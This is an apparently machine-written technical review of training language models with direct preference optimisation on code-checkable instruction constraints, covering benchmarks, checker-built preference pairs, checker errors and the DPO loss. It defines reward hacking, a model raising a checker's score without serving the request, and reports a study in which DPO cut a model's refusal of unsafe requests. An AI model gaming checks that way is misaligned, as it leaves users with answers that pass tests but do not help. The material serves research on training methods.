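# Direct preference optimisation for instruction following: do gains on checkable rules carry over to general helpfulness?

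## Checkable instructions and the methods that train on them

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one labelled better than the other. For most prompts, a person or another model has to label the responses, but a few lines of code can check some instructions, such as a request to stay under 50 words. Developers use such code both to test models and to produce training data, because it takes almost no compute and returns the same result every time. It is less clear how much the training helps users. A model that has learned to keep to word limits may have become better at following instructions in general, or only at keeping to word limits, and it may have become worse at answering the question.

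One prompt in IFEval, the most popular test of this kind, begins "Who built the first artificial ice rink?" The user then wants the name, location and year, each under a numbered label, in fewer than 487 words. The question is the *request*, the task the user wants done. The labels and word limit are *constraints*, explicit conditions the response must meet. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced IFEval, includes a response of about ten words that names John Gamgee, London and 1876.

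A *checker* is a program that returns pass or fail for one constraint on one response. For the word limit, it takes the response and the number 487, counts the words, and returns a pass. (Zhou and colleagues verify only this part of the prompt; a second checker could search for the three labels.) The checker doesn't receive the question about ice rinks, so replacing Gamgee with the wrong person or London with the wrong place wouldn't change the verdict. An accurate history of ice rinks would fail if it ran to 500 words.

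For this reason, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, give each model two scores. *Constraint satisfaction* is how often its responses pass the checkers. *Response quality* is how well they answer the request, scored from 1 to 10 by a judge, which is another language model that reads the request and the response. Some constraints also need a judge because nobody has a program to check them. Zhou and colleagues give the example "write with a funny tone", which has no clear standard. Constraints that code can check are *hard* constraints, and the rest are *soft*.

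### IFEval and IFBench

IFEval has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, which cover keywords to include or avoid, length, language, capital letters, punctuation, and layout such as bullet points or a title in double angle brackets. Many types take a value, so one type yields many constraints. To build the prompts, Zhou and colleagues appended one to three randomly chosen constraints to a base request, then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest. They then reviewed the results by hand.

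The strict score runs the checker on the response exactly as the model wrote it, so some responses fail for trivial reasons. If the user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type break the match. The loose score therefore checks eight versions of the response, made by keeping or removing the first line (often "Sure, here it is:"), the last line and the asterisks in every combination. The response passes if any version does. This can pass responses that break the instruction, since an answer that is too long may fit the limit once its first line is removed.

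Accuracy can also be measured per prompt or per constraint. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the response meets every constraint, while instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met. A response that meets two of three constraints counts as a failure at the prompt level but as two passes out of three at the instruction level. For GPT-4 in November 2023, strict prompt-level accuracy was 76.9% and loose instruction-level accuracy was 85.4% on the same responses.

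Later papers differ in which of these scores they report. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four, *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) gives the strict score at both levels, and Yoon and colleagues, who test on IFBench, use the loose prompt-level score. When a paper reports an "IFEval score" without saying which one, the choice can change the result by eight points, more than some training runs gain.

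By 2025 IFEval no longer separated strong models from weak ones. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) note that many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only two billion parameters. They attribute this to overfitting. IFEval's 25 templates are fixed and public, and developers had started to write training data from them. The technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, an Nvidia model, describes combining synthetic instructions with constraints from IFEval's list. A high score may therefore reflect general skill at following instructions or only practice on these 25 rules.

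The same team built IFBench as a replacement. It has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, such as writing every Nth word in French, keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and never starting two consecutive words with the same letter. The requests come mostly from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and annotators confirmed that each request is compatible with its constraints. Prompts carry one or two constraints, with strict and loose scoring as before. In a second, multi-turn setting, the user asks the model to rewrite its earlier answer to meet a constraint. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50% when the test came out. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that some of the rules look contrived.

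IFBench is meant to measure performance on *held-out constraints*, kinds of constraint that did not occur in training. Whether a constraint is held out depends on the training data as well as the test, and IFBench overlaps slightly with IFTrain, a set of 29 constraint types that Pyatkin and colleagues also released for training. Both contain a rule, in almost the same words, that puts a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. Other rules are similar; for example, IFTrain has a rule to include one palindrome, and IFBench has a rule to include ten. Most of IFBench's 58 types have no such close match in IFTrain, but a gain on IFBench after training on IFTrain comes partly from rules the model has nearly seen.

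*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither test's score reflects the request. A response about Napoleon on the Moon scores as well as one about Gamgee in London. This matters more when people treat the scores as a measure of instruction following in general. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation platform, rates instruction following by IFBench constraint satisfaction alone.

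### Tests that need a judge

Soft constraints and open requests need a different kind of test, such as *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which has 820 instructions with constraints on content, situation, style, format and the pattern set by examples. It starts from a plain request and adds one constraint at a time, up to five. Code scores the closed-ended tasks, and GPT-4 scores the open-ended ones. The benchmark reports the share of responses that meet all their constraints, the share of individual constraints met, and how many consecutive levels a model passes, starting from one constraint.

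*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) presents ComplexBench, which breaks 1,150 instructions into 5,306 yes-or-no questions. The benchmark uses code to answer questions about counting and keywords, because on those questions GPT-4 alone agreed with human annotators 82% of the time, compared with 95% when combined with code. Some questions are labelled "helpfulness" and test whether the response completes the basic task, regardless of whether it meets the other constraints.

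*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most demanding of the three. Human experts wrote its 1,645 prompts, many of them long conversations, and gave each a list of up to 20 criteria. They kept only prompts on which a model had failed. OpenAI's o3-mini judges every criterion, and a response passes only if it meets them all.

Two older tests deal mainly with requests that carry no constraint. AlpacaEval 2 gives 805 such requests to a model and to GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, and the win rate is the average probability that it prefers the model's answer. The judge favours long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that telling the baseline model to be detailed raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 23%. They then fitted a regression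 that separates the effect of length from the effects of the model and the request. Setting the length difference to zero in this regression narrowed the range to 42–52%.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories including writing and coding. A judge grades the answers. When GPT-4 was the judge, it agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. MT-Bench only partly tests open requests, since two categories are mathematics and coding and some follow-ups add a constraint, such as rewriting a blog post so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

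### Training on a checker's verdicts

A language model writes a response piece by piece and gives every possible next piece a probability, so any complete response has a probability too. Training makes some responses more likely. The same checker can supply the training signal for all three methods below. The methods differ in the responses they use and where those responses come from.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good responses. Before training, the checker removes the sampled responses that fail, so the model learns only from those that pass.

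DPO trains here on *rule-verified pairs*. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, labelled "chosen" and "rejected" according to the checker's verdicts. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO measures progress only by how far this relative likelihood has shifted from its value in the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start of training. Standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, with responses written before training begins, often by other models.

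In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes new responses throughout training rather than learning from a fixed set. Checkers score each batch of responses, and the model is updated slightly before it writes the next. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores each response against others written for the same prompt. Yoon and colleagues, for instance, sample eight responses per prompt and reward each with the fraction of constraints it meets. Suppose a prompt has two constraints, and three responses meet both, two meet one and three meet neither. The average reward is 0.5, so GRPO makes the three full successes more likely and the three failures less likely, and leaves the other two roughly as likely as before. When all eight get the same reward, the rewards don't contribute to the update. RLVR often also uses a frozen reference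 model to penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

Where a method's training responses come from affects how far its results apply to other methods. Under RLVR, a model can happen upon a new trick for passing the checker during training, be rewarded for it and use it more often. Standard DPO can teach only the contrasts already in its pairs. Raising the measured score in ways that don't serve the measure's purpose is called *reward hacking*. Much of the direct evidence for reward hacking with checkers comes from RLVR, so the findings may not apply to DPO, or not to the same degree.

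### How far a gain can carry

If a model passes the checker more often after training on word limits like the one in the ice-rink example, the improvement could generalise to four different extents.

| Distance | Example | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The same rule, reworded or with a new value | "Keep it below 60 words" | IFEval, if its types were in the training data |
| A new checkable rule | An emoji at the end of every sentence | IFBench, if its types were not |
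| A soft constraint | "Answer in the style of Shakespeare" | The style prompts in FollowBench; parts of ComplexBench and AdvancedIF |
| An open request with no constraint | "Who built the first artificial ice rink?" | AlpacaEval 2, most of MT-Bench |

Transfer cannot be assumed even when only the numbers in a rule change. Pyatkin and colleagues tested this case with RLVR, for example by training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on limits of 1 to 20. Transfer to soft constraints is harder to measure because FollowBench, ComplexBench and AdvancedIF all include length or format rules as well. A model can raise its overall score on any of these benchmarks by improving on hard constraints alone, so evidence about soft constraints has to come from the separate category scores.

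General helpfulness here means how well a model answers an open request with no constraint (the last row). Response quality on constrained prompts is related and sometimes gives an early warning of problems, but a model could give a less thorough answer when a prompt includes a difficult rule and still answer well without one.

MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K tests mathematics with school-level word problems. Every question in both has a short correct answer. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench partly because MMLU could not effectively distinguish models trained for chat from their base models, although users strongly preferred the chat models. A steady MMLU score after training on constraints is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers are as useful as before.

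In practice, these abilities do not always improve together. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* reports that SFT on carefully selected examples improved scores for knowledge and answer quality without a matching gain on IFEval. Jiang and colleagues compared finished models and found that WizardLM-13B, a small open model, scored higher than GPT-3.5 on an earlier version of AlpacaEval (89.2 to 86.3) but completed fewer consecutive levels of FollowBench (2.2 to 2.9).

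## How a checker's verdicts become preference pairs

To build rule-verified pairs, developers write constraints with a checker for each and attach the constraints to requests. They then sample several responses to every prompt, run the checkers, and pair a response that passes with one that fails. Suppose a model writes eight answers to the ice-rink question under a 50-word limit, and five meet it. Any of those five can be the chosen response, and any of the three that are too long can be the rejected one. If each response can be used only once, the prompt yields three pairs.

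Since checkers don't test whether a response answers the request, the chosen response can be wrong and the rejected one accurate. Developers can reduce this problem, and how they do so also affects how much a model learns from each pair.

### Checkers written by a model

Writing checkers by hand limits how many constraints a dataset can have. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024) automated most of this work with AutoIF, a pipeline they describe in *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*. Alibaba's Qwen team also used AutoIF for its public Qwen2-Instruct models.

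In AutoIF, people write only a small set of seed constraints, each with a single condition, such as using words that begin with B. A language model rewrites these to produce more constraints. For each constraint, it writes several checkers and test cases that specify what a correct checker should return. AutoIF keeps a checker only if it runs and gets more than half of the test cases right, and keeps a test case only if more than half of the checkers get it right. It keeps a constraint only if at least one checker and one test case survive.

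The same model writes the checker and these unit tests, so the tests measure only whether the two agree. If the checker ignores spaces when it applies a limit of "under 20 characters", the test cases will probably ignore them too, and the faulty checker will pass.

Back-translation is meant to catch such mismatches. The model reads a checker's code and writes the instruction the code seems to enforce. A second model, which classifies whether one sentence follows from another, compares this instruction with the original constraint. AutoIF discards the constraint if the two contradict each other. It keeps constraints that the second model labels neutral, so a checker that is slightly too strict may get through.

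AutoIF next attaches each constraint to random requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. Some combinations make no sense, such as a request for a news article with a limit of two words, so a language model scores how well the request, the constraint and the responses fit together on a scale from 1 to 10. AutoIF drops any sample that scores below 8. This scoring is the only step that takes the request into account. When AutoIF used Qwen2-72B for every model task, 28% of samples passed the filter.

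The checkers then label the responses. A chosen response must pass more than half of the checkers for its constraint, and a rejected response must fail all of them. Responses in between don't enter any pair. If a constraint has three checkers and one is broken, a good response can still pass the other two and count as chosen. AutoIF also turns the test cases into pairs, with the bare constraint as the prompt, so part of its data contains no request.

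Filtering removes most of the generated samples. Qwen2-72B produced 123,000 samples, which left 10,000 examples for SFT and 4,000 pairs for DPO. GPT-4, which scores higher on programming tests, produced 210,000 samples, which left 25,000 examples and 15,000 pairs.

Dong and colleagues measured what the filters contribute by removing them one at a time. They trained Qwen2-7B with SFT and then with online DPO, in which the model writes responses during training and the checkers sort them into new pairs. The full pipeline raised the loose prompt-level score on IFEval by 3.0 points. Removing back-translation lowered the score by 0.8 points, removing the match score lowered it by 1.4, and removing the unit tests lowered it by 1.6. Removing every filter lowered it by 2.2 points, which is most of the gain. Filtering therefore mattered more than the number of samples for a small model trained with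 machine-written checkers.

A stricter threshold doesn't always help. When Dong and colleagues varied the share of checkers that an SFT response had to pass, performance peaked at 0.8 and declined when the response had to pass all of them. They attribute the decline to having less data. Another possible reason is that when a response must pass every checker, one faulty checker can reject all the good responses.

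Later pipelines use similar tests with other thresholds. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* draws pairs from a combined pool of responses. It requires a generated checker to run and to get more than 80% of six test cases right (at least five). A response counts as positive only if it passes the checker for every relevant constraint.

### Which pairs work best

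AutoIF changes many things at once, so its results can't show what makes one pair more useful than another. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*. They wrote 23 code-checkable constraints that differ from IFEval's, including using no full stops, capitalising every vowel, and giving each sentence more words than the last. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct stripped the constraints from existing prompts, wrote similar requests, and worked four, five or six of the new constraints into each. This gave about 48,000 prompts, roughly 16,000 for each number of constraints.

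Many of these prompts are hard. One requires a story about a boy lost in a shopping mall, with a prescribed opening sentence of 26 words. Each sentence must be longer than the one before, so the fifth, which must begin with "shouting", needs at least 30 words. The story must also contain seven words of exactly 12 letters and none longer.

A response to a prompt with *k* constraints gets the score

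score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ) / k,

where each *v* is 1 if the response passes that checker and 0 if it fails. Kim and colleagues could then choose exactly how good the two responses in a pair should be, for example three constraints met against none.

One of the two ways they produced responses was rejection sampling, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 64 independent responses to each prompt and a program selected pairs with the desired scores. Generating more responses per prompt improved the trained model up to about 32, after which the benefit levelled off.

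The alternative is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a response in stages. At each stage the model writes four possible continuations, then finishes the response four times from each. A continuation's value is 80% the average score of those finished responses and 20% the model's own judgement of whether the text suits the request in topic, characters and tone. The search extends continuations with a high value but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. Both responses in a pair continue the same opening. The model's judgement guides the search, but only the checkers determine the labels.

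Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each kind of pair and measured how often its responses met every constraint in an IFEval prompt, averaged over 16 responses. The model scored 71.71 before DPO. The table gives its IFEval scores after DPO with rejection sampling on prompts with four constraints.

| Constraints met by the rejected response | Chosen response meets three | Chosen response meets all four |
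|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.04 | – |
| 1 | 78.66 | 79.24 |
| 2 | 74.60 | 77.44 |
| 3 | – | 74.09 |

The gap between the two responses matters more than how good the chosen one is. A chosen response that breaks one constraint works about as well as a perfect one when the rejected response breaks three more constraints than the chosen one (79.04 and 79.24). When the gap is only one constraint, DPO still improves the model, but by less than half as much.

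Contradictory labels could explain part of this. If the chosen response meets three of the four constraints and the rejected one meets two, the rejected response may meet the constraint that the chosen one breaks. The pair then trains the model to break that constraint. This would happen in half of such pairs if the failures fell at random. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test for judge models, excludes these cases by keeping a pair only if the better response does at least as well on every constraint. However, contradictions are impossible when the chosen response meets all four constraints, and the score still drops from 79.24 to 74.09 as the rejected response improves.

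A more likely cause is that two independent responses also differ in many other ways. They may tell different stories in different words, so if they differ in only one constraint, most of what DPO makes more likely is unrelated to that constraint. The experiment with shared openings fits this explanation. Tree search scored higher than rejection sampling in 11 of 16 matched comparisons on IFEval for prompts with four or five constraints, usually by less than a point. Its average advantage was about 1.5 points when the pairs differed by one constraint, but only about 0.1 when they differed by two or three. Shared openings therefore seem to help mainly when the checker's verdicts are close. Kim and colleagues doubt that the small overall gain justifies the extra complexity.

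Mixing large and small gaps gave inconsistent results. With tree search and four constraints per prompt, replacing some of the worst rejected responses with better ones raised the IFEval score from 78.49 to 79.97. With five constraints per prompt, the same change lowered it from 78.88 to 78.47.

In the third experiment, Kim and colleagues varied the number of constraints in the training prompts while keeping the gap between the responses at three. With rejection sampling, the IFEval score was 79.70 after training on four constraints, 79.51 on five and 77.83 on six. Even on test prompts with six constraints, the model trained on six did worse than the model trained on four, meeting all the constraints 12.28% of the time rather than 14.27%. With tree search, this difference almost disappeared (14.45% and 14.40%), but it returned when the gap between the responses was two.

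Difficulty may not be the only reason. A gap of three is three quarters of the constraints in a four-constraint prompt but half of them in a six-constraint prompt, so the pairs for harder prompts also had less relative contrast. The scores also can't be compared across experiments. Pairs from five-constraint prompts, with the chosen response meeting four constraints and the rejected response meeting one, gave IFEval scores of 76.56, 78.95 and 79.51 in the three experiments, probably because Kim and colleagues matched the size of the training sets within each experiment but not between them.

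### Why easy prompts supply most of the pairs

Kim and colleagues could form a pair even when the chosen response broke a constraint. Many pipelines require the chosen response to meet every constraint, so hard prompts often produce no pair. For example, a model that meets each constraint 70% of the time, independently of the others, will meet all the constraints in a five-constraint prompt only 17% of the time.

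Pyatkin and colleagues built DPO pairs from prompts with up to five constraints. They sampled responses from five models and paired a response that met every constraint with one that broke at least one of them. Qwen-72B met every constraint on only 26% of the prompts, Llama-3.1-405B on 21%, Tülu-3-70B on 15%, Yi-34B-Chat on 10% and Llama-3-8B on 6%. Allowing one failure would have raised Llama-3.1-405B to 44%, Tülu-3-70B to 35%, Yi-34B-Chat to 26% and Llama-3-8B to 16%.

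Of the prompts that models got fully right, 54% had one constraint and 2% had five, whereas an even spread from one to five would have put 20% at each number. Every chosen response answers one of these prompts, so the pairs mostly show the model how to meet one constraint at a time, although the prompts were meant to teach it to combine several.

Prompts can also be too easy, because a pair needs a failing response as well as a passing one. Pyatkin and colleagues used five models but found that most got the same easy prompts right and the same hard prompts wrong, which limited how often one model failed where another passed. They ended up with pairs for 31,751 prompts.

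Sampling from several models can also mix differences between the models into the preference pairs. Qwen-72B passed more than four times as often as Llama-3-8B, so it will tend to supply more of the chosen responses and fewer of the rejected ones. The two responses in a pair can then differ in length or use of headings as well as in the constraint, and DPO cannot separate these differences from the one that determined the label. Kim and colleagues avoided this by taking both responses from the model they were going to train.

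Pyatkin and colleagues see the shortage of pairs as a reason to prefer RLVR, which can also learn from hard prompts. Part of that advantage comes from partial credit rather than reinforcement learning itself. Their RLVR reward adds up the constraints a response meets, so meeting three out of five earns more than meeting two. Kim and colleagues built DPO pairs that make the same distinction. A developer who accepts only perfect chosen responses loses that distinction, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the stricter requirement gains little, at least when the rejected response is much worse.

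### Changing the instruction to make a pair

Developers can change an instruction to make a failure likely, rather than wait for a model to fail. *IOPO* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) starts with an instruction and a response that follows it. Qwen2-72B-Instruct adds, deletes or revises constraints until the response no longer complies, then writes a new response to the changed instruction. For example, if the first instruction sets a limit of 50 words, the second might require at least 100. The data covers soft constraints such as tone, and the labels come from the same model acting as a judge. It keeps only the new responses to which it gives full marks.

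This gives two instructions, *x₁* and *x₂*, with a matching response to each, *y₁* and *y₂*. If *r(x, y)* is the score that the model in training implicitly gives to response *y* for instruction *x*, IOPO trains it to make

r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) larger than r(x₁, y₂) + r(x₂, y₁).

Each response is preferred once and rejected once. Qualities that make *y₁* attractive under both instructions, such as polished prose, therefore cancel out, leaving only its fit with the instruction.

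Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 52.7 on strict prompt-level IFEval after ordinary DPO and 59.9 after IOPO. For the DPO run, Qwen2-72B-Instruct had deliberately made the rejected responses worse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 71.5 after DPO and 78.2 after IOPO. Much of this improvement came from the data. When Zhang and colleagues kept IOPO's paired instructions and swapped responses but compared only responses to the same instruction, as DPO does, the models scored 56.7 and 77.9. That version had two comparisons for every original instruction, which may account for some of the gain. Still, swapping responses between similar instructions looks useful even with the standard DPO objective, and developers could do it with constraints that code can check.

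In *MuSC*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the rejected response by leaving constraints out. The model being trained splits an instruction into its constraints, drops 30% of them at random (but never the first, which usually states the task), and writes one response to the full instruction and one to the shortened version. Both are then treated as answers to the full instruction, with the first as the chosen response and the second as the rejected one. Training uses a form of DPO that weights some words more than others.

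Dropping constraints worked better than replacing them. On CFBench, where a model judges responses to instructions with several constraints, Llama-3-8B-Instruct met every constraint on 24% of prompts before training. This rose to 34% after training with dropped constraints, but only to 28% when Huang and colleagues reversed the constraints or substituted unrelated ones. They attribute the smaller gain to rejected responses that strayed too far from the original instruction. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.1% to 23.4% with dropped constraints and fell below 21.1% with reversed or substituted ones.

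MuSC never checks whether the chosen response meets the constraints or whether the rejected one breaks them. In the paper's own illustration, the instruction asks for a four-line poem about the night that doesn't mention the moon or stars, but the chosen poem begins with "Moonlight". The rejected poem is still worse, because it has only three lines and mentions stars, but DPO would also make the forbidden mention of moonlight more likely. A checker could have flagged the chosen poem if it searched for "moon" inside longer words.

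### When the checker is wrong

A checker can give a false pass, accepting a response that breaks the constraint, or a false fail, rejecting one that meets it. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) compared several verification methods and found that each existing one had either a false-pass or a false-fail rate of about 10%. The new method it proposes made fewer errors, but 23 of them were false passes that occurred because GPT-4.1 had to copy each response into the checker and changed the text. The checker then approved the altered text instead of the original response.

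A checker that wrongly passes 10% of failing responses can do much more damage on hard prompts than on easy ones. If only 20 of 100 responses to a hard prompt meet the constraint, the checker will pass those 20 and 8 of the failures, so 29% of the possible chosen responses are mislabelled. If 80 of the 100 had met the constraint, only 2 of the 82 passes would be wrong. Hard prompts therefore supply fewer pairs and less reliable ones. In the mislabelled pairs, both responses break the constraint, so the model learns to prefer one failure to another for reasons unrelated to the rule.

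Random errors like these mainly dilute the training signal. Systematic errors are worse, because a model trained with DPO can learn the pattern. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools, a language model wrote a checker for Markdown, a text-formatting markup. The checker required a heading, a list and emphasised text, and human annotators had to relax it to accept any one of the three. If the original checker had been used to make pairs, every chosen response would have contained all three, and the model would have learned to use far more formatting than the user asked for. Another generated checker was supposed to test only whether a response was valid JSON, a data format, but it also counted the words. A valid response of the wrong length would have failed both the format rule and the length rule.

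A checker's rule can also conflict with the prompt. Kim and colleagues define one of their constraints as two versions of a response separated by dashes, but one of their example prompts requires six plus signs instead. If the checker follows the definition, it fails a response that obeys the user and passes one that uses dashes. The same prompt requires every vowel to be capitalised and also prescribes an opening sentence in ordinary spelling. No response can satisfy both constraints unless the checker for the opening ignores capitalisation. Kim and colleagues excluded contradictory combinations of constraints, but they apparently missed this one.

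Even counting sentences is difficult for a program. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports an audit of 25,000 verdicts from checkers for 30 constraints. Excluding cases with known discrepancies, the verdicts agreed with those of a second set of checkers 99.98% of the time. Ten constraints had no discrepancies. For others, the checker split sentences at every full stop followed by a space, including the one after the number in a numbered list. It also counted full stops inside code, so a response with five sentences and a block of code could be counted as having eight sentences. Removing the code before counting would fix the second problem.

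If a checker counts list numbers as sentences, its effect on the model depends on whether the prompt sets a maximum or a minimum. If the prompt allows at most five sentences, the checker wrongly fails short answers that contain a numbered list, and DPO on the resulting pairs discourages lists. If the prompt requires at least eight, the checker wrongly passes answers that reach eight only because of their list numbers, and DPO encourages the model to add more list numbers.

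## What the DPO loss learns from a pass or a fail

DPO uses the checker only to determine which of the two responses passed. It does not use the word count or the reason for the failure. Training compares the probabilities of the two complete texts and widens the gap between them, so the model can learn from any difference between the texts, including differences unrelated to the constraint.

### From a reward to a loss

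Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from an objective that reinforcement learning from human feedback already used. The aim is to find the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is the model's response, and *r(x, y)* is the reward, a number for how good the response is. π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that response, and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the responses that π writes. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The positive number β (beta) sets the size of the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

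This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The best model multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. Computing Z(x) is impractical because it is a sum over every possible response. Taking natural logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

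Preference data contains comparisons rather than rewards. The Bradley–Terry model links the two by assuming that response *y₁* beats *y₂* with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. DPO can therefore do without a separate reward model and train the language model π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable weights, to make the observed labels probable. For a chosen response *y_c* and a rejected response *y_r*, the loss is

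−log σ(m), with m = β(h_c − h_r),

where h_c = log(π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)), and h_r is the same expression for the rejected response. These log-ratios measure how much more or less likely each response has become since training began. The margin *m* compares them, and training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

### The gradient and beta

For each pair, a training step moves the weights in the direction

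β × σ(−m) × [∇ log π_θ(y_c | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_r | x)],

where ∇ marks the change in θ that raises a quantity fastest. The bracket makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−m) is a weight for the pair. It starts at 0.5, approaches 1 if the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, and approaches 0 as the margin grows. When Rafailov and colleagues left it out, the model could degenerate.

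Suppose β is 0.1. Before training, both log-ratios are zero, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Training then raises the chosen response's log-ratio to 2, making it 7.4 times as likely as before, and lowers the rejected response's to −3, making it one-twentieth as likely. The margin is now 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. The pair's weight is 0.38, about three quarters of its starting value, so DPO still pushes the responses apart. With a β of 0.5, the same change would give a margin of 2.5 and a weight of 0.08, about 15% of its starting value. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference model. Common values lie between 0.03 and 0.1.

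Pass-or-fail labels weaken β's control over how far the language model drifts from the reference model. The Bradley–Terry model suits human raters, whose disagreements mean that a better response wins often but not always. A passing response always beats a failing one, and the Bradley–Terry model gives a win a probability of 1 only when the difference in reward is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when one response always wins, the optimal language model gives the other a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. In practice, developers stop training long before that point, so both β and the number of training steps limit the drift.

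Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the gap a finite target. In *Lecture 6* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert writes the IPO loss as the squared distance between h_c − h_r and 1/(2β). With a β of 0.1 the target is 5, which the pair in the example has just reached, so IPO would stop widening the gap while DPO would continue.

### When the chosen response becomes less likely

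The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. If they were −4 and −9 instead of +2 and −3, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss 0.474. But the chosen response would be 55 times less likely than before training, and the rejected one about 8,100 times less likely. The loss can therefore fall without the model becoming more likely to write the chosen responses.

The average log-ratio of chosen responses can also rise only so far. Suppose the model already meets a 50-word limit five times in eight, and both responses in each pair come from that model. Passing responses then hold 62.5% of the probability, which training can raise to at most 100%, so their average log-ratio can't exceed log(1/0.625), or 0.47. If the average gap between chosen and rejected log-ratios is 5, at least 4.5 of it has to come from making the rejected responses less likely, unless the model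 memorises the particular responses in the pairs.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. The lost probability must go to other responses, which the checker may never have tested. Displacement is benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

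Razin and colleagues produced both kinds by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as lower-case "yes" gained most.

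They explain this using the vectors that a language model stores for each word or piece of a word. DPO shifts the model's internal state along the difference between the vectors of the two answers. Similar answers have similar vectors, so most of what they share cancels, and what remains can point towards words with an unrelated or opposite meaning.

For longer responses, they derived a score for how similar the model's internal states are across the two texts, then trained models on subsets of ordinary preference data. The chosen responses lost more likelihood as the subset's score rose, and gained likelihood in the low-scoring subsets. Overlap in wording did not predict the effect. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that pairs with a shared opening worked slightly better than independent pairs.

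In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. When a maximum word limit decides the label, the rejected response is always longer, so these pairs may be especially prone to displacement. This is an inference, because Razin and colleagues did not test rule-verified pairs.

The clearest harm came from training models to refuse unsafe requests. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and DPO trained the model to prefer one to the other. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses prevented the fall. Adding an SFT term, which rewards a higher likelihood for the chosen response, also prevented it but raised refusals less than training on the filtered pairs did. When a checker wrongly passes a response, it creates a similar pair, in which both responses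 are failures.

Displacement also occurs on test data, where *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that chosen and rejected responses both became much less likely after DPO. It doesn't always do harm. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, quality first improved as the chosen responses lost likelihood and declined only after a certain point. The paper points out that developers often apply SFT to the chosen responses before DPO, so the reference model already imitates those responses and almost any movement away from it makes them less likely.

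### Features that predict the label

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive what DPO would produce if it reached its optimum and the chosen and rejected responses were independent draws:

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × (π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x))^(1/β).

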